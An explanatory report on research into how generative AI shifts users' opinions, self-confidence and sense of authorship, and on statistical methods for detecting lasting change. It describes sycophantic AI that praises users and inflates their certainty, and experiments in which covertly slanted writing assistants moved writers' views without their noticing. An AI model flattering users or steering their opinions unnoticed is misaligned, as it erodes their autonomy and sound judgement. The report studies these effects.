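# How using generative AI changes people's beliefs, confidence and view of themselves, and how long the changes last

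## What counts as an indirect effect of AI on its user?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. Besides the material they asked for, users may come away with a different opinion, more or less confidence in their own ability, or a changed idea of who they are. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) have run a growing number of experiments looking for these changes, and their results conflict on several points.

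Suppose a person is writing a short essay on whether social media is good for society. An AI assistant suggests the next few words as they type, and the writer accepts some suggestions and ignores others. The finished essay may lean further to one side than it would have without help. The writer's opinion may also have changed, as may their confidence in being able to argue a case. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this sort with 1,506 people, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Outside judges rated the sentences in each essay, and the writers answered a survey about their opinions after they had finished. Both the essays and the writers' opinions shifted towards the side that the researchers had set the assistant to favour.

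An indirect effect is a change in the user that the user did not ask for and that is distinct from the output the AI helped to produce. If someone writes an essay with AI, the essay is the output, and a resulting change in the person's opinion or confidence is an indirect effect. (In statistics, the same phrase means an effect that runs through an intermediate variable.) From here on, this report covers only changes in the person, and the quality of the output is a poor guide to them. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with an AI writing coach. Evaluators found the texts broadly similar in quality, but the writers' sense that the text was theirs was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale for the two assisted texts. Some of that gap could come from the tasks themselves, since nobody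 wrote a proposal or a cover letter without AI for comparison.

### What researchers measure in the person

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, and researchers usually measure it by agreement on a rating scale. The central question in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?"

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can organise and carry out the actions needed for a particular result. This is the psychologist Albert Bandura's definition, as given in *Unpacking the dual psychological paths of employee-AI collaboration on creativity*; he proposed the concept in 1977. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy*, a pilot with 13 Korean undergraduates, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked students to rate items such as "I was able to use evidence effectively to support my claims"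 from 0 to 100. This item shows a difficulty with the concept, because a student who answers it after an AI has helped to build the argument may be rating what the two of them did together. Students with AI help at every stage averaged 82.2 points, and students without AI averaged 61.8. These averages establish nothing, because one group had four students and the other had two, and one student who was used to writing with AI pulled the lower average down. But Song and colleagues use them to draw a useful distinction between belief in one's ability to write with AI, which full assistance may build, and belief in one's ability to write alone, which it may leave unchanged.

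Creative self-efficacy is the belief that one can produce new and useful ideas. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) measures it both in general ("I am good at coming up with new ideas") and for the task just done ("My responses to the task were creative"). After working with an image generator, a designer could agree more strongly with the second statement without thinking any differently of their own talent. Creative identity is how much creativity matters to one's sense of self. The Short Scale of Creative Self, a questionnaire that *Human-Robot Creative Interactions (HRCI)* (2022) reproduces, has items for creative identity, such as "Being a creative person is important to me", and for belief in one's ability, such as "I trust my creative abilities".

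Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their performance, so a questionnaire item cannot measure it alone. A researcher might ask "How many of these 20 questions do you think you answered correctly?" and compare the answer with the score. Someone who guesses 16 but scores 12 is overconfident by four. Self-efficacy can rise while calibration gets worse. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 HCI papers on AI and the self, cites a study of chatbots that help people reflect on their health. The chatbots raised users' self-efficacy, but users overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and put off seeking medical help.

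Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, regardless of who holds the legal rights. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) measures it with statements such as "I feel like I am the author of the text", including one about being accountable for the text. The feeling is about a particular text, so a low score after writing one cover letter with AI is weak evidence of how the writer sees themselves in general.

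Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with and praise users whether or not they deserve it. Because it is the AI's behaviour, a user questionnaire can measure only its effects, for instance by asking after a conversation about a quarrel, "How sure are you that you were in the right?" *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, summarises earlier findings that sycophantic AI makes users more convinced that they are right. In those findings, users also trust and prefer sycophantic AI even when its advice leaves them with less constructive intentions, so their approval doesn't show that the advice served them well.

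These measures cover only part of what people mean by "the self". *AI-Mediated Self* gives the example of a person who writes an application essay with AI help, then reads it and objects that it "does not sound like me". The essay might present the applicant as more confident than they intended. It might join past experiences into a career story that the applicant does not recognise, or dwell on prestigious achievements and pass over experiences that matter more to them. Writing such an essay is also one way a young person decides what to say about themselves, and a grade for the finished text does not measure that process.

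The review finds six such framings of the self in its 102 papers, which date from 2013 to July 2025. The most common, found in 59 papers, treats the self as a set of psychological needs and capabilities. Experiments and self-efficacy scales belong under this framing. The other five treat the self as formed in relationships, presented to an audience, worked on through reflection, based on values, or told as a life story. A paper can fall under several framings.

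The same review sorts AI's roles into four groups: a tool that stays under the user's control (69 papers), a collaborating partner (88), a mirror for private reflection (54) and a representative that speaks for the person (24). A system's role does not determine how close it comes to the user's sense of self. In one study, participants saw AI-written letters from a future self as representing themselves, but often saw chat-based agents as friends or counsellors. The review proposes a scale of closeness from "separated", where users treat AI as an outside tool, to "merged", where the boundary between a person's own thought and an AI's suggestion collapses. Even at the separated end, according to the review, a tool may affect users' confidence without their noticing. The scale is the reviewers' interpretation, and nobody has yet shown that closeness predicts how much a user changes.

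### Persuasion, side effects and loss of skill

Discussions of how AI affects people often cover deliberate persuasion, side effects of ordinary use and loss of skill together. The three differ in what changes and in whether anyone intended the change.

In deliberate persuasion, someone gives an AI the goal of changing a person's belief. Bengio, Clare and colleagues distinguish two forms in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that people endorse their new beliefs, while manipulation pursues a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. They add that researchers disagree about the boundary between the two.

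A user's opinion can shift as a side effect of getting help with a text or an answer to a question, without anyone trying to persuade them. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model "may be opinionated by accident", with leanings that its own developers may not notice. In philosophy, *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) considers how to morally judge influence that arises from an interaction without an identifiable human intention behind it. In research on robots, *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) similarly distinguishes influence that designers build in, for example by making engagement the system's goal, from influence that emerges as a by-product of long personalised use.

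Researchers have not settled on what counts as manipulation. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* that writers' attitudes moved towards an assistant's position. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman of Cornell University, called such influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as requiring a goal, and an assistant with an accidental bias has no goal in that sense. The experiments are borderline cases because the researchers gave the assistant its slant on purpose, while the participants were only using it to write. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to learn what such systems could do, so the size of their effect does not show how far an everyday assistant moves its users.

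Persuasion experiments are still the best available source on how long beliefs stay changed by AI, because they have the longest follow-ups. Bengio and colleagues list one with 2,190 participants in which a three-turn conversation with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Jakesch and colleagues questioned participants in the same session as the writing, as did Song and colleagues. However, a belief that someone has argued over openly may last for a longer or shorter time than one they absorbed while writing.

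Loss of skill is a change in what a person can do. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The study measured performance, so its finding would hold even if the doctors' opinion of themselves had not changed. The wider evidence is thin. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026), which looked only for harms, gathered 584 empirical papers, of which just 21 concerned AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

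Self-reports make it hard to tell a change in skill from a change in self-belief. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical-thinking behaviours, but the participants rated themselves. The heavier users may have been thinking less critically, or they may have come to rate their own thinking lower. The finding is also a correlation, so people who already had a low opinion of their reasoning may have turned to AI more often.

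Skill is relevant here when it affects what people believe about themselves. According to Bandura's theory, people build self-efficacy largely from mastery experiences, meaning their past successes. Two papers on AI at work start from that idea but make opposite predictions. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* argues that AI help makes success more frequent and so raises creative self-efficacy. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* argues that when AI takes over the critical tasks, workers have fewer successes of their own, which lowers their self-efficacy. The disagreement is about whom workers credit with the success.

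In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who had seen the AI's advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves, which suggests that they gave the AI some of the credit. Participants who declined the advice also gained confidence, possibly because they had found that they could manage without it.

### Momentary states, carryover and lasting change

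A person who has just finished writing a text with AI may feel capable, or feel that the work was hardly theirs. This feeling is momentary and may be gone by the next morning. If it also appears when the person later does a task without AI, it has carried over. A change is lasting only if it is still present at a follow-up measurement days, weeks or months after the interaction.

An experiment reported by Penn State shows how researchers separate a momentary reaction to AI from an effect that carries over. Participants completed a writing task by hand, in active collaboration with AI, or by copying and pasting AI output. They then answered questions about self-efficacy, ownership and the meaningfulness of the work. Everyone did a second task by hand and answered the same questions again. A difference between the groups after the first task could be a momentary reaction to the tool, but any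 difference after the second must have lasted beyond the use of AI, if only for minutes.

Effects can also fail to carry over from one subject to another. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, participants became more confident about the task at hand, but seemed to fall back on older beliefs about their ability when they judged themselves in other contexts. Some surveys skip the sequence and ask people to report their own change. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (2026), for example, uses the item "I feel more confident in my skillset after using GenAI in this course." Responses to this item reflect how students feel about the change when they respond, but establishing a lasting change requires repeated measurement and a comparison group.

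### Why researchers see a risk, and what others hope for

Bengio and colleagues treat these effects as a matter of autonomy, which they describe as the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act accordingly. In their account, autonomy involves authenticity, meaning that people's values and motives are their own and do not stem from manipulation or deception, and agency, the freedom and ability to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. Authenticity is relevant when an assistant shifts a writer's opinion. Bengio and colleagues liken such shifts to automation bias, the habit of relying too much on automated output and discounting what contradicts it. They also worry about the information from which people form beliefs, since AI systems can introduce subtle errors and often give answers that match the user's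 stated preferences at the expense of accuracy.

They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people working with AI, get little access to data on real use, and have produced few long-term studies, which makes it hard to tell "short-term adjustments to new tools" from shifts that persist. Of the 102 papers reviewed in *AI-Mediated Self*, 72 raise concerns about agency and autonomy, 62 about identity and authorship, 57 about relationships and emotions, and 48 about confidence and meaning, including miscalibrated confidence. The reviewers took these concerns mainly from the papers' discussion sections, so the counts reflect what researchers worry about more than what they have observed.

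Researchers also describe what users may gain. Bengio and colleagues note that AI can make medicine and science easier to understand and can help people discuss divisive topics constructively. They call the conspiracy-theory experiment an example of arguably beneficial persuasion. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) lists gains that concern how users see themselves, including a place to explore one's identity without fear of judgement, and higher self-efficacy and a greater sense of autonomy at work. It also lists possible long-term harms, including less trust in oneself, a loss of ownership and purpose in work, and a self-concept that becomes more like the chatbot's personality.

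Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that current training methods favour the immediate gains. Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of individual responses, and a response that makes users feel capable tends to be rated well whether or not they become more capable. The paper draws on existing literature, presents no new data, and cites only one study for the drift in self-concept. Its point about timing also applies to research. Most of the benefits it lists appear at once and most of the harms would take months or years to appear, so a study that ends when the user closes the chat window is more likely to find the benefits.

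## How can a lasting change in a user be detected?

To detect a lasting change, researchers have to measure people some time after they used the AI and compare the result with how the same people would have scored without it. Researchers have to estimate that second score, because the same person cannot both use the AI and go without it. Their designs differ mostly in how good the estimate is.

### Surveys and before-and-after studies

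The simplest design is a single survey. A researcher asks people how often they use AI and how confident they are as writers, then looks for a correlation. If frequent users are less confident, the cause could run in either direction, as with the critical-thinking survey described earlier. A demanding new job may also have both increased people's AI use and lowered their confidence. A single survey can show how common a pattern is, but it cannot separate these explanations.

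Following the same people over time at least establishes the order of events. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their opinion. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models, so the data can show whether one model changes opinions more than another. But everyone talked to an AI, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of four weeks of news or of answering the same questions repeatedly. The 770 participants were the 29% of 2,644 registrants who completed every conversation and questionnaire and passed the quality checks. People who found the conversations unconvincing may have dropped out sooner.

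Before-and-after studies also run into regression to the mean. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, even if nothing has happened to them. Francis Galton first described this in the heights of parents and children, as *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts. A score on any one day reflects a person's usual level plus some luck, and someone with a very low score has probably had bad luck too. If the average and spread of scores stay the same, then

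expected second score = average + correlation × (first score − average)

where the correlation is between the two measurements. Suppose the average confidence score is 50 and the correlation is 0.7, and a researcher offers an AI writing coach to students who averaged 30. Those students would average 36 the second time without any coach, and a before-and-after study would credit the coach with six points.

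*Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* describes a service for older people that seemed to reduce hospital stays. Some patients may have joined just after a health crisis and would have recovered anyway. Similarly, when AI studies recruit anxious students, lonely users or people with strong misconceptions, some participants might have improved without using AI.

### Calculating the effect and how much of it lasts

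Random assignment deals with much of this. If chance decides who uses the AI, both groups should on average regress to the mean, learn from practice and react to the news to the same extent. Researchers can then subtract one group's change from the other's:

effect = (AI group's score now − its score before) − (comparison group's score now − its score before)

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, used it in an experiment with 400 people. Half had a 12-minute conversation in which an AI encouraged intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. The others talked with the same model for the same time about healthcare, pets or firefighters. Humility rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.073 in the second,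 so the effect was 0.187 points. Without the second group, the researchers would have overestimated the effect by about 40%. Because both groups talked to an AI, the figure measures the effect of the humility conversation and excludes any general effect of talking to an AI.

To find out how much of an effect lasts, researchers divide the later effect by the earlier one:

retention ratio = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect

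Here is an invented example, with average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Before | Immediately after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 50 | 58 | 55 |
| Comparison group | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Effect | | 7 | 3 |

The immediate effect is (58 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 7 points. At follow-up it is (55 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 3 points, so the retention ratio is 3/7, or 43%. A researcher who had tracked only the AI group would have seen an eight-point gain shrink to five points and reported that 63% remained. The effect fell by four points, three because the AI group's score dropped and one because the comparison group's score kept rising.

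The gap between a treated group and a comparison group can shrink mostly because the comparison group changes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. One group discussed their misconceptions with an AI that tried to correct them, another read a textbook passage, and a third had a neutral conversation with an AI. Immediately afterwards, the first group's belief was 36.6 points lower than the neutral group's on a 100-point scale. Two months later the gap was 20.8 points. Only 6.0 points of the shrinkage came from belief rebounding in the first group. The other 9.8 points, or about 62%, came from the neutral group, whose belief had weakened without any correction. Part of that weakening was probably regression to the mean,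 because the study had selected each participant's strongest misconception.

On these figures, the AI conversation retained 57% of its effect relative to the neutral conversation, but 84% relative to the textbook passage. A retention ratio therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the comparison group. The ratio is also unreliable when the immediate effect is small, because dividing by a small number means that a little random error in it changes the result a lot.

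### Testing people without the AI

The Penn State writing experiment had two phases. Participants did a first task with or without AI, and then everyone did a second task without it. A workplace writing study discussed later uses the same design. Because nobody had AI on the second task, a difference between the groups on that task reflects a difference in the people. The fair comparison is with people who never had the AI. A drop from the first task to the second within the AI group proves little. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, people often do worse simply because they have lost a useful tool.

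In a maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who practised with an AI tutor scored 0.36 higher than the comparison group during practice, on a scale from 0 to 1. On an exam without AI, they scored 0.004 lower. The exam came only minutes after the practice, which is common in two-phase studies and limits what such studies can show about lasting change. A person's confidence at that moment may reflect tiredness or annoyance at losing the AI's help, either of which could be gone the next day.

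The same experiment shows how the method of assignment affects statistical significance. A second group of students used a plain chatbot and scored 0.054 lower on the exam. The standard analysis gave a p-value of 0.02. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.) But the experimenters had assigned whole classrooms to the chatbot, so the study had only 44 units, in uneven groups. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used methods suited to so few units, the p-value rose to 0.11.

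The second task also has to measure what researchers intend it to measure. In another re-analysed experiment, medical students trained with different kinds of AI support and were then tested unaided on 30 cases that followed a hidden rule. The correct answer to all 30 was "positive", so students who scored higher may have learned the rule, or they may just have become more inclined to answer "positive".

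Only a delayed follow-up can show whether a difference lasts, and researchers also need an immediate measurement to tell whether it has faded. Long delays are rare. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that controlled trials of AI use typically last only weeks, partly because participants drop out when they have to return at scheduled times.

Participants also use AI outside the study, which can distort a follow-up in either direction. If people in the comparison group start using a chatbot at home, they may catch up with the AI group, and the effect will seem to have faded. Continued use by people in the AI group who liked the tool may sustain a change that would otherwise have disappeared. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by recording everyone's AI use between measurements, or by asking some participants to abstain.

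### Daily diaries and deactivation

In a daily diary study, participants answer a few short questions every day. Researchers can then compare each person's days of heavy AI use with the same person's other days, which rules out stable differences between people, such as personality, as an explanation. They can also check whether a change in confidence comes before or after a change in use. The comparison does not rule out causes that vary from day to day. For example, a looming deadline could make someone use AI more and doubt themselves more, so the two would rise together in the diary. Answering the same questions every day may also make people more aware of their habits. Mitchell and colleagues classify diaries as field studies, which capture natural behaviour but cannot establish causes on their own.

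In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a technology and randomly assign some of them to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and eleven short daily surveys let the researchers see when the groups began to diverge. This design lets researchers study people with established habits. An experiment that introduces people to AI needs participants who have never used it, and they are becoming harder to find.

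A deactivation experiment detects effects that depend on continued use, but it can miss the most lasting ones entirely. If years of AI use had permanently changed someone's view of their own ability, two weeks without it would not undo the change, and the two groups would look alike. The experiment may also pick up effects of the interruption itself, such as irritation or extra attention to one's habits. Its results apply to people who are willing to stop, in this case for $40 a week.

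Among participants who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. Researchers normally keep participants who broke the rules in their assigned group, because removing them would undo the random assignment. This usually makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of complete abstinence.

### Why finding nothing at follow-up proves little

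Many studies find an effect immediately and no significant effect later, and it is tempting to conclude that the effect has gone. Often the study was too small to tell. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. At the usual settings of 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, a two-group comparison needs roughly

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. With 200 people per group, researchers can reliably detect an effect of 0.28.

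The sample size a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a fraction r of the original effect with the same power takes 1/r² times as many people. If a study needed 200 people per group to detect the original effect, it would need 200 ÷ 0.4² = 1,250 per group when 40% of the effect remains, and about 10,200 when 14% remains. With only 200 per group, it would have about a 20% chance of detecting the effect if 40% remains and about a 7% chance if 14% remains, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate.

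These numbers assume that researchers compare only final scores. Measuring participants beforehand as well makes the comparison more precise and multiplies the required sample by about 1 − c², where c is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. At a correlation of 0.7, the sample falls by about half. Dropout raises the number of people needed at the start. If a fifth of participants drop out, a study that needs 1,250 people per group at follow-up has to start with more than 1,560.

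Researchers often misread non-significant results. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect.

In the misconceptions experiment, a loss of statistical significance could be mistaken for a fading effect. Among participants who answered every questionnaire, the AI conversation's advantage over the textbook passage was 8.7 points immediately and 8.1 points two months later. The published article described the later advantage as no longer statistically reliable, although its size had barely changed. To find out whether an effect has faded, researchers need to test the change in the effect itself. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues did this with all 375 participants and detected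 no change.

That result is also non-significant, so it doesn't prove that the advantage stayed the same. To show that, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, set out the procedure for psychologists. The researcher first decides on the smallest effect that would matter, say five points in either direction. One test then checks whether the data rule out an effect of at least five points upwards, and another does the same downwards. If both succeed, any remaining effect is probably too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that running both tests is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, lies within the limits. If part of the interval lies outside, researchers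 have not established equivalence, and if the interval also includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

For the comparison with the textbook, the interval for the change over two months ran from −4.1 to 7.2 points, which fits within limits of 7.5 points but not within limits of five. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues chose these limits after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that 7.5 points is about three quarters of the original advantage. Falling within the wider limits is therefore poor evidence that the advantage lasted, because a result could do so even if most of the advantage had been lost.

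Mahjabin and Baten report no detectable decay in intellectual humility after two weeks, with a retention ratio of 1.02. Their 95% interval for the loss extends to 0.091 points, about half of the original 0.187-point effect. Some of the effect clearly remained, but they cannot rule out a substantial decline.

### Participants who guess the hypothesis

People in a study may work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the idea of demand characteristics, the cues that reveal a study's purpose. He was struck by how eager participants were to help. Someone who has just discussed humility with an AI for 12 minutes can easily guess why a questionnaire about humility follows.

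In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) tested how much participants change their responses to fit what they think researchers expect. They told some of the 2,252 online participants what results they expected. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Among those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% later named generosity as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. The informed group gave 35 cents on average and the uninformed group gave 32, but the difference was not significant. Moral judgements and attitudes towards groups didn't shift significantly either. Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects in such studies are probably smaller than 0.20 standard deviations.

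That is reassuring for large immediate effects but less so for follow-ups, where the remaining effect may itself be smaller than 0.20. Demand effects also vary by setting. Woodley and colleagues cite an analysis of mostly in-person studies, many with students, that found an average of 0.21. They also cite earlier experiments in which directly asking participants to do the researchers a favour moved behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06. Some participants instead act against the hypothesis they suspect. Habitual players of violent video games, for example, played down their aggression when they thought researchers were trying to link it to gaming.

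The best protection is a comparison group whose task seems equally purposeful, so that both groups have similar reasons to please the researchers. Zhao and colleagues had their comparison group give up AI for one day partly for this reason. Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they think the study was about, or present the follow-up as a separate survey. They can measure the demand effect directly by telling some randomly chosen participants the expected result, as Woodley and colleagues did.

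### Participants who disappear

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may stop being comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. In the misconceptions experiment, 88% of the AI group, 92% of the textbook group and 80% of the neutral group answered the two-month questionnaire. In the deactivation experiment, 85.9% of the two-week group and 74.3% of the one-day group completed the final survey, even though Zhao and colleagues chose the one-day comparison partly to limit unequal dropout. Money may explain the gap, because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group only $5.71.

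Researchers can partly correct for dropout by reweighting the participants who remain. If participants with low initial confidence had a 50% chance of staying, each one who stayed is counted twice, to stand in for one who left. This corrects for dropout related to characteristics the researchers measured, but not for dropout caused by something unmeasured, such as an argument with the chatbot in the second week.

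Researchers can also calculate how much uneven dropout could bias the result. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008), the economist David Lee proposed trimming the group that kept more of its members until both groups have the same share left. In the deactivation experiment, this would mean removing 36 people, about 14% of those in the two-week group who completed the survey. The researcher removes the 36 highest scores and calculates the effect, then restores them, removes the 36 lowest and calculates the effect again. The two results are the limits for the effect among people who would have answered whichever group they were in. The method assumes that being assigned to one group rather than the other doesn't make some people answer and others drop out.

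Lee developed the method to study a job-training programme that affected who had a job, and therefore whose wages researchers could observe. Four years after assignment, his limits for the programme's effect on wages were −3.7% and 11.2%. An older method that allows for every possible value of the missing wages gave limits of −75% and 80%. Lee's limits widen as dropout becomes more unequal between groups, because the researcher has to trim more scores.

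### What people report, and how many questions they answer

Researchers can't observe attitudes and self-efficacy directly, so they mostly have to ask people about them. But a person's answers to a questionnaire can change without any lasting change in the person. Mahjabin and Baten calculated that an individual's humility score had to rise by 0.78 points before random error became an unlikely explanation. In the group that had discussed humility, 14.5% of people passed this threshold, but so did 4.5% of the comparison group. Some of those who passed it in the first group would therefore probably have done so without the discussion.

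Behaviour can serve as a check, but it can be hard to interpret. Mahjabin and Baten used no behavioural test because, they argue, politeness in a disagreement may reflect humility or just a wish to avoid conflict. For AI use, computer records are the better measure. Two weeks after the deactivation experiment, participants who had abstained for two weeks reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than those who had abstained for one day. In the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Participants may have misjudged their use, or those who shared their records may have differed from the rest.

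Studies of indirect effects also tend to measure many outcomes, such as confidence, ownership, creativity, loneliness and mood. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers can guard against this by naming their main outcomes in advance and applying a stricter standard to the rest. Zhao and colleagues named loneliness and emotional state beforehand and left those results uncorrected. For the others they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. This raised one follow-up p-value from 0.025 to 0.050. A faded effect is already hard to detect in a sample of ordinary size, and it is even harder to detect when it is one of many outcomes.

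## Do people take on the opinions and errors of an AI they work with?

In most experiments so far, people's opinions and judgements moved towards those of an AI they had just worked with, whether or not the AI was right. How long the changes last is much less clear.

### Writing with a biased assistant

The work on opinions goes back to the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Participants replied to a mock Reddit post in at least five sentences. Two groups wrote with an assistant that offered suggestions from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. For one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other, why it is bad. A third group wrote without an assistant.

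Afterwards, 45% of the people who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, both less than half the shift of about 0.5 in the essays themselves.

Participants were paid $1.50 for the task, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On average, though, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% unchanged from the assistant. People who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the most slanted essays, but the slant was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes.

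Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because people who have already stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. The assistant had affected these recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations, so they were a poor substitute for opinions recorded before the writing.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) addresses this question and several others. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

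In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then rated their opinion on a five-point scale, with questions on unrelated topics mixed in to hide the study's purpose. People who used the autocomplete were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. Roughly 30% of the autocomplete group did not accept any of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted as well.

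People who accept no suggestions are not a random sample, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone could bias the result. The bias probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position than average.

In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers this time measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.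 Participants who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

Few people noticed the assistant's slant. About three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues had found that participants were more likely to notice that the assistant was unbalanced when it contradicted their opinion (30%) than when it shared it (10%).

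The researchers therefore expected a warning to help, as similar warnings do against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others right after it. Neither message reliably reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The experiment divided 1,097 people into several groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but it does show that warning labels can't be relied on as a remedy. People who know the suggestions were biased still don't know how much the suggestions shaped their opinion, so they can't easily correct for it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each suggestion.

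Neither experiment included a delayed measurement, so we don't know whether the half-point shift lasted until the next day. The survey weeks before the second experiment gave a baseline, but Dolan reports that the researchers measured only short-term effects after the writing.

### Why writing might change an opinion

One explanation is that the assistant may mention arguments that the writer had not considered and finds convincing. If that were the full explanation, a list of the same arguments should influence writers as much as autocomplete does, but it influenced them less. The influence should also grow as arguments accumulate, but in the social media experiment the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. The comparison with the list is not quite fair, because readers can skim a list, whereas a suggestion appears while the writer is thinking about that sentence.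 The autocomplete group may therefore have taken in more of the same information.

Self-perception theory, developed by the psychologist Daryl Bem, offers a different explanation. It holds that people without a firm opinion work out what they think by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would. Someone who has just written three sentences in favour of standardised tests would conclude that they support them. The theory predicts the largest shifts among people who had weak opinions and accepted many suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues did find a strong influence on people who often accepted suggestions, but people also accept more suggestions when they already agree with the assistant, so the correlation may not mean that accepting suggestions changed their opinions.

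Two findings fit the self-perception explanation less well. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted their opinions, although they had no AI-written text from which to infer an opinion. Self-perception could still explain their shift if the suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words. The shift also occurred despite a warning, which should have weakened it by giving writers a reason to attribute what they wrote to the AI.

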